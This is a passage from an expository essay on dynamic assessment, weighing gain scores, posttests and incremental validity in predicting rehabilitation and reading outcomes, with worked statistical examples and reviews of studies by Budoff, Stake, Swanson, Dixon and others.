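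Learning-potential scores could predict outcomes even if gain scores were unreliable. In the review by Boosman and colleagues, learning potential significantly predicted how well patients did in rehabilitation in five of six longitudinal studies. Pure noise can't predict anything, but the scores in that review include posttests, which could predict the outcome simply because they reflect how able a patient was to begin with.

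### What the first session leaves behind

Retesting may itself also cause a low retest correlation. The card-sorting test has essentially one solution. Once patients know that the cards are sorted by colour, shape or number and that the rule changes after ten correct answers, the second pretest no longer measures what they can do without teaching.

Here are three invented patients who take the whole test twice, two months apart:

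| | First pretest | First posttest | First gain | Second pretest | Second posttest | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 30 | 58 | 28 | 56 | 58 | 2 |
| Emil | 30 | 45 | 15 | 43 | 55 | 12 |
| Femke | 30 | 32 | 2 | 31 | 45 | 14 |

Dora learned the rules at once and remembered them, so she had almost nothing left to learn at the retest. Femke needed both lessons. Ranking the patients by gain therefore gives opposite orders on the two occasions, while ranking them by posttest gives the same order both times. This happens even though the measurement was sound and nobody's capacity to learn changed. Gain scores can be unstable simply because patients remember what they learned the first time, so comparing retest correlations on a test like this one is somewhat unfair to gain scores.

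Using different material for the second session helps only in part. People who took the Bay Area word-list test several times got new words each time, but their scores still rose somewhat, apparently because they had become more aware of how the words were related in meaning. On the reaction-time task, Oliveira and colleagues found that students learned more in the second week when its trials were more like the first week's. But this similarity had no detectable effect on the retest correlation, so such carry-over probably isn't the main reason the learning score was so unstable.

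A tester could avoid the problem by teaching two unrelated skills of the same general kind and checking whether the same people improve at both. But a low correlation could then also mean that people who learn one skill easily don't necessarily learn the other easily.

### The posttest as the score to use

The posttest looks like the best choice on the evidence so far. In the word-list study, it was as steady as an ordinary test, and it was the only score whose correlation with everyday functioning was significantly higher than the pretest's. It involves no subtraction or division, and it is less affected by what people remember from an earlier session. Train-before-test, which gives language models the same training before comparing them, also uses a score taken after training.

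The posttest also differs from the pretest in what it measures. In the brain-injury study, the card-sorting pretest had no significant correlation with any other cognitive test. The posttest correlated at .32 to .37 with three measures of memory for words, and at .26 with two language tests. Boosman and colleagues think this is because patients have to understand a spoken explanation and remember it while they sort the cards. Someone planning rehabilitation might want to know whether a patient can do this, since much of rehabilitation consists of spoken explanations.

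The objection is that the posttest doesn't measure gain, since a person can score high by learning a lot or by having been good at the task already. Healthy volunteers had a higher median posttest score than patients, 55 against 51, so by that measure they had more learning potential. By the gain ratio the two groups were equal, at .5. The median rose by 14 cards for the patients and 9 for the volunteers, which makes the patients look like the better learners. Using the posttest score puts the people these tests were designed for at a disadvantage when they start low.

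Mattes and Roheger (2020), in *Nothing wrong about change*, argue that a correlation with posttest scores doesn't by itself show who benefits from cognitive training. If education correlates with the posttest, for example, it may have correlated just as highly with the pretest, and then the posttest correlation is no evidence of who gained. They simulated thousands of training studies, with trained and untrained groups, in which one characteristic truly influenced how much people gained. With 200 people and a reliability of .8, analyzing the posttest alone detected this influence 59% of the time, and analyzing the simple gain detected it 63% of the time.

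Adding the pretest to the analysis raised both figures to 71%. The posttest, the simple gain and the residual gain then gave identical estimates of the characteristic's influence. They had to match because the gain is the posttest minus the pretest. When the pretest is already in the equation, subtracting it from the posttest lowers the pretest's weight by exactly one and leaves the other weights unchanged. A fourth score, the gain divided by the pretest, did worse, at 66%.

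Researchers doing this kind of study therefore have little need to choose between the posttest and the gain, as long as they include the pretest in their analysis. A clinician who needs one number for one patient still has to choose. To find out what the patient can do after an explanation, the clinician should use the posttest and describe it that way, not as learning potential. Measuring how much the patient learned requires a comparison with the pretest, which gives a less reliable result.

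Test designers can also use problems that nobody can solve alone. Everyone then starts from zero, so the posttest and the gain are the same number. *Static and Dynamic Assessment of Intelligence in ADHD Subtypes* describes a test for children aged 7 to 10 that comes close to this. It has 14 problems that children do not solve spontaneously but can solve during a learning session. Seven belong to the learning phase, and the other seven use the same rules plus a new one. When more than 200 children repeated the test one month later, their two scores correlated at .71, about as steady as the posttest in the word-list study. However, a starting score of zero can hide large differences, as the floor did in the puzzle test.

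## How to tell whether help adds anything to a prediction

In Fiszdon and Johannesen's word-list study, the posttest correlated more strongly with patients' everyday functioning than the pretest did. When testers say that a score reached with help predicts an outcome, they may mean that it correlates with the outcome, that it correlates more strongly than an ordinary score does, as in this study, or that it improves a prediction already based on the ordinary score. This improvement is the score's incremental validity, and a school that already has ordinary scores needs to know how large it is before paying for a dynamic test.

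To calculate it, a researcher predicts the outcome from the static score, predicts it again from both scores, and compares the shares of variance explained. If the pretest correlates r₁ with the outcome, the posttest correlates r₂ with it, and the two tests correlate c with each other, then:

increase in explained variance = (r₂ − c × r₁)² / (1 − c²)

Suppose the pretest correlates .50 with an end-of-year exam, explaining 25% of the variance in exam scores, and .7 with the posttest, as in the running example. The result then depends on the posttest's correlation with the exam. The weights are in standard deviations, as in Embretson's results.

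| Posttest's correlation with the exam | Variance explained by both tests | Weight of pretest | Weight of posttest | Gain's correlation with the exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .55 | 32.8% | .23 | .39 | .06 |
| .50 | 29.4% | .29 | .29 | 0 |
| .35 | 25.0% | .50 | 0 | −.19 |
| .25 | 27.0% | .64 | −.20 | −.32 |

A posttest that correlates .35 with the exam predicts exam scores when used alone, but it adds nothing to a prediction from the pretest, because the pretest already contains all its information about the exam. If the posttest instead correlates .50 with the exam, the same as the pretest, adding it explains another 4.4 percentage points of the variance in exam scores.

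The posttest also improves the prediction at .25, but its weight is negative, so of two children with the same pretest score, the one who did better after the lesson will probably do worse in the exam. A tester who reported only the increase in explained variance could mistake it for evidence of learning potential.

### Why the data should set the weights

Predicting from the gain alone gives the two tests equal and opposite weights, since k × gain is k × posttest − k × pretest. A child who goes from 80 to 98 therefore gets the same forecast as one who goes from 120 to 138. This can hide how much the posttest adds to the prediction. When the posttest correlates .55 with the exam, it explains nearly 8 percentage points more of the variance in exam scores than the pretest does alone, but the gain alone explains less than half of 1%.

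This is why Cronbach and Furby advise entering both scores and estimating the weights from the data. In their example, an experiment measures how well people's skin conducts electricity at rest, then under stress, and then under stress again after a drug or a placebo. They would use the resting level as a separate predictor rather than correct for it by subtracting it from both later measurements. This should make the analysis more precise if the resting measurement is unreliable.

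Adding the gain to the pretest, rather than replacing the pretest with it, does no harm. If a and b are the weights of the two tests, then:

a × pretest + b × posttest = (a + b) × pretest + b × gain

When a regression includes the pretest, the gain gets the same weight that the posttest would have had. So if gains predict grades "after controlling for the pretest", this shows only that the posttest adds something to the prediction.

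The pretest and posttest often both have positive weights, which is less favourable to learning potential than it sounds. Of two children who start at 80, the one who reaches 98 has a better forecast than the one who reaches 90, as a learning-potential tester would expect. But of two children who finish at 98, the one who started at 90 has a better forecast than the one who started at 80, despite gaining 10 points less. If a larger gain predicted a better outcome among children with the same final score, the pretest would have a negative weight. When both weights are positive, the best forecast comes from adding the scores, not from subtracting one from the other.

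### A second test without any teaching

The posttest also measures the ability that the pretest measured, and a second measurement improves a prediction even if nobody has learned anything.

Suppose true ability correlates .6 with the outcome and doesn't change between two parallel tests, each with a reliability of .8. One test explains .6² × .8 = 28.8% of the variance in the outcome. Averaging the two tests cancels some of the error, which raises the reliability to 2 × .8 / (1 + .8) = .89 and the variance explained to .6² × .89 = 32.0%. Each test has a weight of .30 in the prediction.

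The gain in this example is pure error and does not correlate with the outcome. But once the pretest is in the equation, the gain also gets a positive weight. A child who scores higher on the second test than on the first was probably unlucky on the first, so the gain helps correct the pretest score.

Retesting adds more when the tests are less reliable:

| Reliability of each test | Explained by one test | Explained by two tests | Increase (percentage points) |
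|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | 32.4% | 34.1% | 1.7 |
| .8 | 28.8% | 32.0% | 3.2 |
| .7 | 25.2% | 29.6% | 4.4 |
| .5 | 18.0% | 24.0% | 6.0 |

A pretest is an imperfect control for ability, and Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how often such a control can mislead researchers. They simulated 120 summer days on which heat drives both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at .49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of .40, only reduced it to .33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, ice cream sales still seemed to predict deaths 92% of the time after controlling for these ratings.

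They also considered two tests, each with a reliability of .8, that measure exactly the same thing, which correlates .5 with the outcome. They calculated that with 300 people, both tests would appear to make their own significant contribution more than 65% of the time. Larger samples make this error more likely because they make it easier to detect the small amount that a second noisy measurement adds.

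Another mistake they describe is to enter an old and a new test into the same model, find that only the new one is significant, and conclude that it predicts better. When both tests are equally good, this can give the wrong answer more than half the time. A researcher who wants to show that a posttest predicts better than a pretest has to directly test the difference in how well they predict.

A second measurement probably doesn't explain all of Embretson's result. Adding modifiability multiplied the explained variance in recruits' accuracy by about 1.4 to 1.5. A second parallel test multiplies explained variance by 2 / (1 + reliability), so it could produce an increase that large only if the pretest's reliability were below .5, which would be low for a test of 28 puzzles. The estimates are rough, though, because so few recruits finished the course.

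### What a fair comparison needs

One solution is to estimate the measurement error and include it in the statistical model. Westfall and Yarkoni did this for 604 adults who had taken two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things. The questionnaires were supposed to measure three of the same traits, including extraversion. In an ordinary analysis, both versions of a trait often seemed to help predict the same behaviour, but this almost never happened when the model allowed for error. When researchers have only one score for each quality, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend trying a range of plausible reliabilities to see whether the conclusion changes.

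An untrained retest group gives a more direct answer. The tester randomly assigns children to get a lesson or no lesson between the two tests, then compares how much the posttest adds to the prediction in each group. In the example above, the dynamic test would have to explain more than 32.0% of the variance, not just more than 28.8%.

The tester could also use the time for a longer static test. If the lesson takes as long as each test, three static tests fit in the same time, and together they would explain 33.2% of the variance in the outcome. No number of parallel tests could explain more than 36%, which is what true ability would explain if it were measured without error. A dynamic test that explained more than 36% would have to contain information that a static test of any length lacks.

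Büchli and colleagues used something close to this design. They randomly assigned 279 pupils to do puzzles with help on a screen, with help from an instructor or with no help, and gave all three groups 32 minutes. Help did not strengthen the correlation between puzzle scores and school grades, but with only about 90 pupils in each group, the researchers could have missed a useful difference. A study needs about 760 children in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a correlation of .5 from one of .6. Giving both kinds of test to the same children can reduce that number, but the first test may then affect scores on the second.

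Help can also raise scores without changing how well they predict. Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar (1998), in *The effect of coaching on the predictive validity of scholastic aptitude tests*, compared randomly assigned groups with and without coaching for the Israeli university entrance test. Coaching raised scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation but did not affect how well they predicted the criterion. If help adds the same amount to everyone's score, the correlation between scores and the criterion does not change.

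Explained variance may also be the wrong measure for a school that has to decide who gets extra teaching. Elliott and colleagues cite a condition proposed by one of them, Beckmann, that a dynamic test should identify more of the children who will have difficulties without wrongly flagging more of the others. Suppose 20 children in 100 will struggle, and a static test flags 14 of them and 16 of the other 80. A dynamic test that flags 17 of the 20 and still 16 of the 80 is an improvement. If it flags 17 of the 20 but 26 of the 80, the school might have got the same result by raising the cut-off on the static test.

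### Predicting old knowledge or new learning

Embretson objected that school grades partly reflect old knowledge, and so do achievement test scores. Suppose an exam score is a pupil's knowledge in September plus what the pupil learns during the year, and the two are unrelated. If knowledge in September has a standard deviation of 12 points and learning has a standard deviation of 5, exam scores have a standard deviation of 13, the square root of 144 + 25.

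A perfect measure of knowledge in September would correlate 12/13 = .92 with the exam, while a perfect measure of how much each pupil was going to learn would correlate only 5/13 = .38. But the learning score would explain the 15% of the variance that the September test cannot, so asking what it adds to the prediction is a fairer test of the learning score than comparing the two correlations.

The problem is worse if the grades are older than the test. Büchli and colleagues tested pupils early in the Swiss school year, when current grades would have been based on one or two exams, so they used report cards from the year before. Because these grades came before the test, they can be used to check whether a score goes with past achievement but not whether it forecasts learning. Büchli and colleagues note that teachers' expectations and pupils' behaviour in class also affect grades.

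How well people learn something new, such as logic gates in Embretson's course, is closer to what a learning-potential score is supposed to predict. But a score that predicts how well they learn logic gates may be a poor predictor for reading or history. Elliott and colleagues expect dynamic tests based on school subjects to predict well only within their own subject. If so, a school would need a separate test for each subject it wanted to forecast.

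Researchers can instead keep the end-of-year exam as the criterion and include an earlier exam among the predictors. This follows Cronbach and Furby's advice to base the expected outcome on everything known about a person at the start. Including the earlier exam removes most of the advantage that old knowledge gives the static test. But the earlier exam also contains error, so a dynamic test may improve the prediction just by measuring old knowledge a second time.

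### Forecasts that depend on what the school does next

The imaginary pupil Olivia has untapped potential that stays hidden unless her teaching changes, so even a good criterion can't show whether a test measured that potential correctly. Elliott and colleagues conclude from her case that how well a dynamic test predicts depends partly on the teaching that follows.

The psychologist Carl Haywood doubted that prediction was worth pursuing. At a 1993 conference, he said there was little satisfaction in correctly predicting that a child would fail. He wanted tests that would show "how to defeat those very predictions". On this view, a forecast of failure is useful if it leads a school to help the child and then turns out to be wrong.

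Haywood's aim is sensible, but neither argument is evidence that a dynamic test works. If Olivia does well, her tester can say that the test revealed her potential, and if she does badly, that the school never gave her the help she needed. Because the tester's claim fits either outcome, neither outcome supports it. Büchli and colleagues come close to the same problem. They expected help to strengthen the correlation with grades, but the correlation was, if anything, lower in the group taught by an instructor. They suggest this could be good news, because the instructor may have narrowed gaps between children that persist in their grades. That may be true, but then either result would have counted in favour of the test.

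Testers can avoid this by saying in advance what teaching a child needs and what should happen if the child gets it. Suppose they find children with equally low static scores, divide them by how they respond to help, and randomly assign half of each group to a new kind of teaching. The claim about Olivia predicts average exam results something like these invented ones:

| Response to help in the dynamic test | Usual teaching | New teaching |
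|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 | 65 |
| Small | 50 | 55 |

The dynamic test predicts nothing under the usual teaching, as Elliott and colleagues would expect, but it identifies the children who benefit most from the new teaching. If both groups had averaged 60 with the new teaching, the teaching would have worked, but the dynamic test would not have helped decide who should get it. Testing whether Haywood's aim has been met requires the same design, because only the children who stay with the usual teaching can show that a prediction of failure would have come true.

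In 2003, Elliott called for studies of whether dynamic assessment leads to recommendations that teachers use and to progress that children would probably not have made otherwise. By 2018, Elliott and colleagues could find no such studies. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* reported in October 2026 that researchers still had less evidence about the consequences of using dynamic tests than about how well the tests predict.

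### Whether gains contain general ability

There is also a theoretical argument that gains shouldn't predict much. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use the term general ability, or *g*, for what these tests have in common, and a test's *g* loading is its correlation with *g*. Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier argued in *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007) that intelligence tests predict success at school and work mainly because they measure *g*. If help raises scores without raising *g*, the gains should predict little.

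The method of correlated vectors can test whether retaking an intelligence test raises *g*. It correlates the *g* loadings of the test's parts with people's average gains on those parts when they take the test again. If retesting raised *g*, the parts with the highest loadings should show the largest gains. Across 64 studies with 26,990 people, the correlation was −1.00 after statistical corrections, so the largest gains were on the parts that depended least on *g*.

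Those studies mostly show the effects of practice, because people took the same tests twice without a lesson. For learning potential, the 2007 paper relied on South African data from Raven's matrices before and after training. Puzzles with higher *g* loadings showed smaller gains (a correlation of −.39), and the loadings fell after the training. Low scorers gained more than high scorers, but regression to the mean would produce that result anyway.

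The other two results depend on applying the method to single puzzles. *Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores* (Wicherts, 2017) shows that this is unsound. The method takes a puzzle's correlation with the total score as its *g* loading. This correlation tends to be highest when about half the group solves the puzzle, and it falls as the puzzle becomes easy for nearly everyone. Even a lesson that raised exactly the ability the test measures would therefore change the loadings. In an example with five questions that measure the same ability equally well in every group, the loadings in a weak group and a strong group correlate at −.72.

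Wicherts also applied the method to two groups, one that had taken Raven's matrices and one that had filled in a questionnaire about anxiety and anger. The results seemed to show that the groups differed in *g*. Defenders of the method point to the corrections used when combining many studies, which Wicherts considers futile in *This (method) is (not) fine*. He is right about single puzzles, because the corrections address noise and restricted samples, while the loadings change systematically with the group's ability.

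The figure of −1.00 comes from whole subtests, where this problem is less severe. But Wicherts cites studies showing that even there the method can suggest that *g* explains a difference when it is not the main cause, or miss *g*'s role when it is.

Even a sound version of the method would describe only average gains. Suppose a lesson helps half the children a great deal, and these children later do best at school. If the lesson had helped the other half instead, the average gain on each part of the test could be the same, but larger gains would predict worse achievement. Researchers have to follow individual children to find out whether gains predict achievement.

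Nor does training always make a score less related to other abilities, as the card-sorting scores of the Dutch patients with brain injuries showed.

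## Whether assisted scores predict later achievement better

In the 1930s the psychologist Herbert Woodrow had people practise simple tasks, such as adding rows of numbers, rearranging letters into words and crossing out letters under complicated instructions. How much they improved generally had no significant relationship to their intelligence test scores. How fast they improved on one task was also a poor predictor of how fast they improved on a parallel task (the correlation was .36). Woodrow concluded that nobody would ever find an ability to improve that was separate from what ordinary tests measure.

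These results concern intelligence, not later achievement. A learning-potential tester could almost welcome them, because a gain score that merely repeated the IQ score would add nothing to it. Stake (1961), in *Learning Parameters, Aptitudes, and Achievements*, thought Woodrow's conclusion was premature because the tasks required little more than quick perception and skill with numbers.

Stake gave 240 children in Atlanta twelve learning tasks that were closer to schoolwork. In one, the child saw a word in a window and had to press the button that went with it, out of nine, while a light showed the right answer after each mistake. In another, the children heard a story about Daniel Boone six times and answered the same questions after each reading. Stake fitted a curve to each child's results on each task. The height of the curve reflected the child's total errors, and its bend reflected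 how fast the child learned. In this table, positive correlations mean that better learners did better at school, and the ranges in the first two rows run across the twelve tasks:

| | Correlation with achievement tests | Correlation with school marks |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors on a learning task | .1 to .6 | .1 to .5 |
| Speed of learning on a learning task | .1 to .4 | 0 to .3 |
| Intelligence test, taken once | .76 to .89 | .62 to .71 |

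Comparing one short task with a full intelligence test is a little unfair, but Stake's twelve tasks together took about four hours per child. Once Stake held ordinary aptitude constant, the learning scores no longer correlated with marks. Stake found no general learning ability apart from what conventional tests already measure. However, the marks dated from about the same time as the tasks, so the study can't show how well the tasks predict later marks. Stake recommended collecting the children's marks again after several years.

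### New lessons for children with low IQ scores

Budoff's group reported better results with children who did badly on ordinary tests. In *Sensitivity and validity of learning-potential measurement in three levels of ability* (1974), Babad and Budoff compared how well an IQ test and a dynamic test predicted teachers' ratings of achievement for 207 third-graders. Both tests predicted the ratings among bright children, but the dynamic test was the better predictor in the two groups with lower IQs.

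Sorting children by IQ favours the dynamic test in such a comparison, because children in the same group differ little in IQ. Suppose both tests correlate .5 with the ratings across all children, and .6 with each other. In the third of the children with the lowest IQs, the IQ test will correlate only .29 with the ratings and the dynamic test .36, although the two tests predict the ratings equally well overall. Sorting probably doesn't fully explain the advantage Babad and Budoff reported, because they reported it only in the lower groups, and sorting should also produce it in the third with the highest IQs.

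A teacher's rating also reflects what a child has already learned. Budoff, Corman and Gimon (1976), in *An Educational Test of Learning Potential Assessment with Spanish-Speaking Youth*, used a criterion closer to new learning. They gave 54 Spanish-speaking pupils in New England the Raven's puzzles and the 45-minute lesson, then a course on electricity, taught in simple Spanish twice a week for seven weeks. The children experimented with flashlight batteries, bulbs and wires. Afterwards they answered questions about real circuits and circuit diagrams, and explained some of their answers aloud.

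The researchers predicted each result from the puzzle posttest, together with IQ scores, age, sex and what the child had known about electricity beforehand. The posttest had these weights, in standard deviations:

| Result after the course | Weight of the puzzle posttest |
|---|---|
| Questions about real circuits | .05 |
| Questions about diagrams | .39 |
| Describing a circuit in words | .14 |
| Explaining why a bulb lights | .24 |

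Only the weight for diagrams was statistically significant, and diagrams are the part of the course most like a shape puzzle. Non-verbal IQ and Spanish vocabulary did not significantly predict any of the four results, and neither did the puzzle pretest when the researchers used it instead of the posttest.

Budoff and colleagues concluded from this that the posttest was the better predictor, but they entered the pretest and the posttest in separate equations, so they didn't compare the two directly. With 54 children and eight predictors, the pretest could easily have missed significance by chance. The result is encouraging mainly because the criterion was right. The children were learning something nearly new, in a language they understood, and the analysis adjusted for what they already knew.

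### Equal correlations and a small addition

Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs (2008) reviewed 24 studies of prediction and found that static and dynamic scores correlated about equally with achievement, but that dynamic scores explained some variance that static scores did not (summarised in Dixon, Oxley and Nash, 2022, *Does Dynamic Assessment Offer An Alternative Approach to Identifying Reading Disorder?*). These findings are compatible because any second test, even a static one, can add to the prediction if it overlaps only partly with the first.

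The 2008 review combined reading, mathematics and general reasoning, so it can't show where dynamic tests are most useful. Since then, most of the work has been on early reading, where three skills come up repeatedly. Phonological awareness is the ability to hear and manipulate the sounds in words, such as by saying "cat" without the first sound. Sound-symbol knowledge is knowing which sounds go with which letters. Decoding is using that knowledge to read a word aloud.

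*Dynamic assessments of word reading skills* (Wood, Biggs and Molnar, 2024) combined 192 correlations from 35 studies of children aged 4 to 10. The dynamic tests correlated .49 on average with measures of word reading, so they explained about 24% of the variance. The correlations were significantly stronger at ages 4 to 7 than at ages 8 and 9.

An average like this can hide the difference between agreeing with a reading test taken now and predicting one taken later. In an earlier analysis of 34 studies, the same group separated the two. Dynamic tests correlated .60 with static tests of the same skills taken at the same time, and .57 with later word reading. A correlation of .57 is respectable, but a school would also need to know how well the static test predicts. If it predicts equally well, the extra variance that the dynamic test explains depends only on how much the two tests overlap:

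increase = r² × (1 − c) / (1 + c)

Here r is each test's correlation with later reading and c is their correlation with each other. The overlap differed a good deal between skills:

| Skill | Correlation of dynamic and static test | Increase if both correlate .57 with later reading (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phonological awareness | .73 | 5 |
| Decoding | .54 | 10 |
| Sound-symbol knowledge | .34 | 16 |

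These increases are probably too high for most real cases, because researchers usually compare the dynamic test with several static tests at once. A second review, led by Dixon, collected the increases actually found in 17 articles on what a dynamic test adds to static ones in predicting children's reading.

| Later outcome | Skill in the dynamic test | Extra variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reading words | Phonological awareness | 4–21% |
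| Accuracy in reading words | Decoding | 1–17% |
| Speed and fluency | Mostly phonological awareness and decoding | typically 1–9% |
| Comprehension | Decoding | 1% |
| Comprehension | Word structure (working out "beastly" from "beast") | 4–33% |

About two-thirds of these studies counted the hints a child needed, and most of the others used a lesson followed by a posttest, so the evidence is much more about performance with help than about raw gains. The ranges are wide partly because the studies compared dynamic tests with very different sets of other predictors. When Fuchs and colleagues added a dynamic decoding test to eight other predictors of first-graders' comprehension, including vocabulary, IQ, attention and reading fluency, it explained only another 1% of the variance. Horbach and colleagues found that a dynamic test given in preschool was the only significant predictor of reading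 comprehension three years later, but they included few other measures.

An increase of 3 or 4 percentage points is about what a second static test can add. An increase of 15 or 20 points is too large to explain that way unless the static test was very poor, as it often is for children who are just beginning to read.

### When most of the class scores zero

Many children who have just started school know no letters, so they all score zero on a static reading test, including those who will learn the letters in a week. Several studies in the review led by Dixon reported such floor effects for static tests. Scores on the dynamic tests were spread more evenly or bunched near the top.

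It is possible to work out roughly how much prediction a floor costs. Suppose a skill correlates .6 with later reading, and a static test measures it without error, except that it is too hard for part of the class:

| Share of children at the floor | Variance in later reading explained by the static test |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 40% | 29% |
| 60% | 23% |
| 80% | 15% |

If 60% of the class scored at the floor on the first test, a second test of the same skill with no floor would add 13 percentage points. If 80% did, it would add 21. A dynamic test can serve as the second test because hints make the puzzles easier, and it would greatly improve the forecast even if it didn't measure anyone's capacity to learn. An easier static test would improve the forecast as well, if someone could write one.

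One result in the same review fits this explanation. Bridges and Catts found that a dynamic test of phonological awareness improved the prediction of kindergarten children's later word reading. In their second sample, they also gave a static test of fluency with sounds, and the dynamic test's contribution was no longer significant.

The floor effect also explains why dynamic tests lose their advantage as children get older. In the 14 articles on reading disorder that Dixon and colleagues reviewed, dynamic tests of decoding and phonological awareness contributed less for older children, while static tests explained more. Older children can read at least a few words, so a static test can distinguish stronger readers from weaker ones. This may be why giving help during the test did not strengthen the link between scores and grades among the fifth- and sixth-graders Büchli and colleagues studied.

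Age may matter less than whether the skill is new. The dynamic tests of word structure added 4 to 33% to the prediction of comprehension for pupils who were in third to sixth grade or aged 14 to 18. This finding comes from only three studies, but they suggest that a tester could keep the advantage with older pupils by testing skills that are still hard for them.

However, a floor in the static test can't explain all of the loss. Gellert and Elbro tested children once, in kindergarten, and followed them through first grade. Their dynamic test, which counted hints, added 7% to the prediction of word reading at the end of kindergarten and 3% in November of first grade. By the end of first grade its contribution was no longer significant. The static scores also came from kindergarten, so they had not improved in the meantime, but the children's reading had changed after a year of teaching. Perhaps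 the ability to pick up sounds quickly matters most in the first months, and other things, such as practice at home, matter more later.

Other tests have predicted achievement over longer periods. Horbach and colleagues taught preschoolers to read an invented script of dots and dashes, which nobody could have learned at home. Every child therefore started at the same point, so the posttest score was almost the same as the gain. The scores predicted reading speed three years later better than IQ or knowledge of real letters did. Other researchers have used Hebrew letters or Chinese characters in the same way. I expect such tests to stay predictive for longer than tests of ordinary English letters, but we can't establish this by comparing the Horbach study with Gellert and Elbro's, because the two studies tested different skills and used different static tests.

 

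### Who responds to tutoring

Schools often want to know which struggling readers will respond to extra help. In *Examining the Predictive Validity of a Dynamic Assessment of Decoding*, Cho and colleagues followed 134 first-graders who had made too little progress during six weeks of ordinary lessons. The children then had 14 weeks of small-group tutoring and took a short word-reading test every week. The researchers used the weekly scores to measure each child's final level and rate of growth.

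The dynamic test taught children rules for reading nonsense words such as "vop", "vope" and "vopping". It explained between 3% and 13% of the variance in response to tutoring that the other predictors did not, depending on which predictors those were. They included static decoding tests, measures of general skills such as vocabulary and IQ, and measures of the child's progress during the first six weeks.

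The last comparison is demanding because six weeks of progress in class is already a response to teaching. A dynamic test that improves prediction beyond that progress could shorten a school's wait. But every child in the study was tutored, so the test may have identified either the children whom tutoring helped most or those who would have read better by spring anyway. Distinguishing these explanations would require an untutored group.

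### Bilingual children and unequal teaching

A static test of English letters partly measures how much English a child has been exposed to. Vanderwood, Linklater and Healy gave 134 English learners a static test of nonsense words in first grade and used it to predict their reading in third grade. The test identified at most half of the children who later had difficulties. Dixon and colleagues say a screening test should usually identify at least 80% of them.

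Petersen, Gragg and Spencer (2018) gave kindergarten children a dynamic decoding test that took about three minutes per child. According to the National Center on Improving Literacy's *What Is Dynamic Assessment and Why Does It Matter?* (2023), the test predicted reading problems in second to fifth grade more accurately than static tests did. The static tests wrongly marked a disproportionate number of Hispanic pupils as at risk, and the dynamic test reduced this bias.

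Wood and colleagues found that dynamic tests correlated with word reading about equally in bilingual and monolingual children. The tests could still have special value for bilingual pupils, because correlations within each group provide little evidence about bias between groups.

Suppose monolingual and bilingual children will read equally well in third grade. On a static test in kindergarten, the monolingual children average 100. The bilingual children average 85 because they have had less exposure to English. The standard deviation is 15 in both groups. A school that gives extra help to everyone below 80 will select 9% of the monolingual children and 37% of the bilingual ones. The test could still correlate .5 with later reading in each group. A dynamic test would remove the bias if the two groups did equally well on it.

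The school could also remove this bias without a dynamic test by comparing bilingual children with one another, provided they have all had about the same exposure to English. If some have spoken it for years and others arrived last month, their static test scores will still reflect exposure as well as ability, and a test that teaches something new is more useful.

There is little direct evidence about children from different cultures and languages, even though testers designed dynamic tests for them. Dixon and colleagues found some evidence that dynamic tests have an advantage in identifying reading disorder among bilingual pupils. Wood and colleagues found few studies of bilingual children. None of the studies in the review led by Dixon set out to test whether dynamic tests predict better for these children.

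### Scores with help and scores that last

Most of these studies used one dynamic score. Swanson and Howard recorded several in *Children with Reading Disabilities* (2005), which tested 70 children, ranging from skilled readers to children with reading disabilities. In one task, the child heard a list of rhyming words, such as "car, star, bar, far", answered a question about it and then repeated the list in order. If the child left out a word, the examiner gave hints, starting with the hint nearest to the mistake and ending, if necessary, with the whole list. A second task used numbers hidden in sentences.

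The initial score was what the child could remember alone. What Swanson and Howard call the gain score was the level the child reached with hints, so it was not a difference between two scores. The maintenance score was the level the child kept up without hints, and the probe score reflected the hints themselves. The children averaged:

| Task | Alone | With hints | Afterwards, without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
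| Rhyming words | 2.25 | 3.21 | 2.70 |
| Numbers in sentences | 2.30 | 3.90 | 2.84 |

About half of the improvement remained on the first task and a third on the second, and some of that may have come from practice. A combined dynamic score helped explain reading and mathematics scores even after accounting for verbal IQ and initial memory scores. But the children took those tests in the same study, not years later. The researchers also chose the groups partly by reading scores, and including both very good and very poor readers tends to raise correlations.

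Swanson's group later followed 78 children, with an average age of 11.6, for three years. *Predictive validity of dynamic testing and working memory* (2011) describes the results as preliminary. The design is useful because it can compare the initial score, the score with hints and the maintenance score as predictors of growth in the same children. The maintenance score is attractive to teachers because they can't keep giving a pupil hints all year.

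Research on adult patients offers less detail of this kind. Learning-potential scores predicted outcomes in most of the rehabilitation studies that Boosman and colleagues reviewed, but a score can predict an outcome without predicting it better than a pretest does. Fiszdon and Johannesen compared pretest and posttest scores on their word list and found that the posttest predicted better.

### Capacity estimated from years of school tests

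Daniel McNeish, Denis Dumas and Kevin Grimm have tried to measure learning potential from the tests people already take as they grow up, without giving anyone a special lesson. Their method, dynamic measurement modelling, fits a curve to each person's scores over the years. The curve rises steeply in childhood and then flattens. The level at which it would flatten is the person's capacity, which *Scoring Repeated Standardized Tests to Estimate Capacity, Not Just Current Ability* (2019) defines as the score to expect once the ability has fully developed.

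One possible curve is:

score at a given age = capacity × age / (age + h)

Here h is the age at which the person reaches half of the capacity. Two invented pupils, Gita and Hugo, have the same score at age 12:

| | Score at 6 | Score at 12 | h | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 45 | 60 | 6 | 90 |
| Hugo | 40 | 60 | 12 | 120 |

An ordinary test at age 12 can't distinguish them. The curve gives Hugo the higher capacity because he started lower and is still rising faster. A gain score relies on the same reasoning and has the same weakness. If Hugo was slightly unlucky at age six and should have scored 42.5, the curve puts his capacity at 102 instead of 120, so a 2.5-point error in one score becomes an 18-point error in the estimate. Real applications are much less fragile than this example because they use more than two tests per person and draw on everyone's data to steady the estimates.

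ASU News' *New statistical model improves the predictive power of standardized test scores* (2019) describes the method as three times more predictive than a single standardised test. In Psych Learning Curve's *3 new reasons why US educational tests should be dynamic*, Dumas and McNeish write that it predicted scores at age 72 three times better than static tests from high school.

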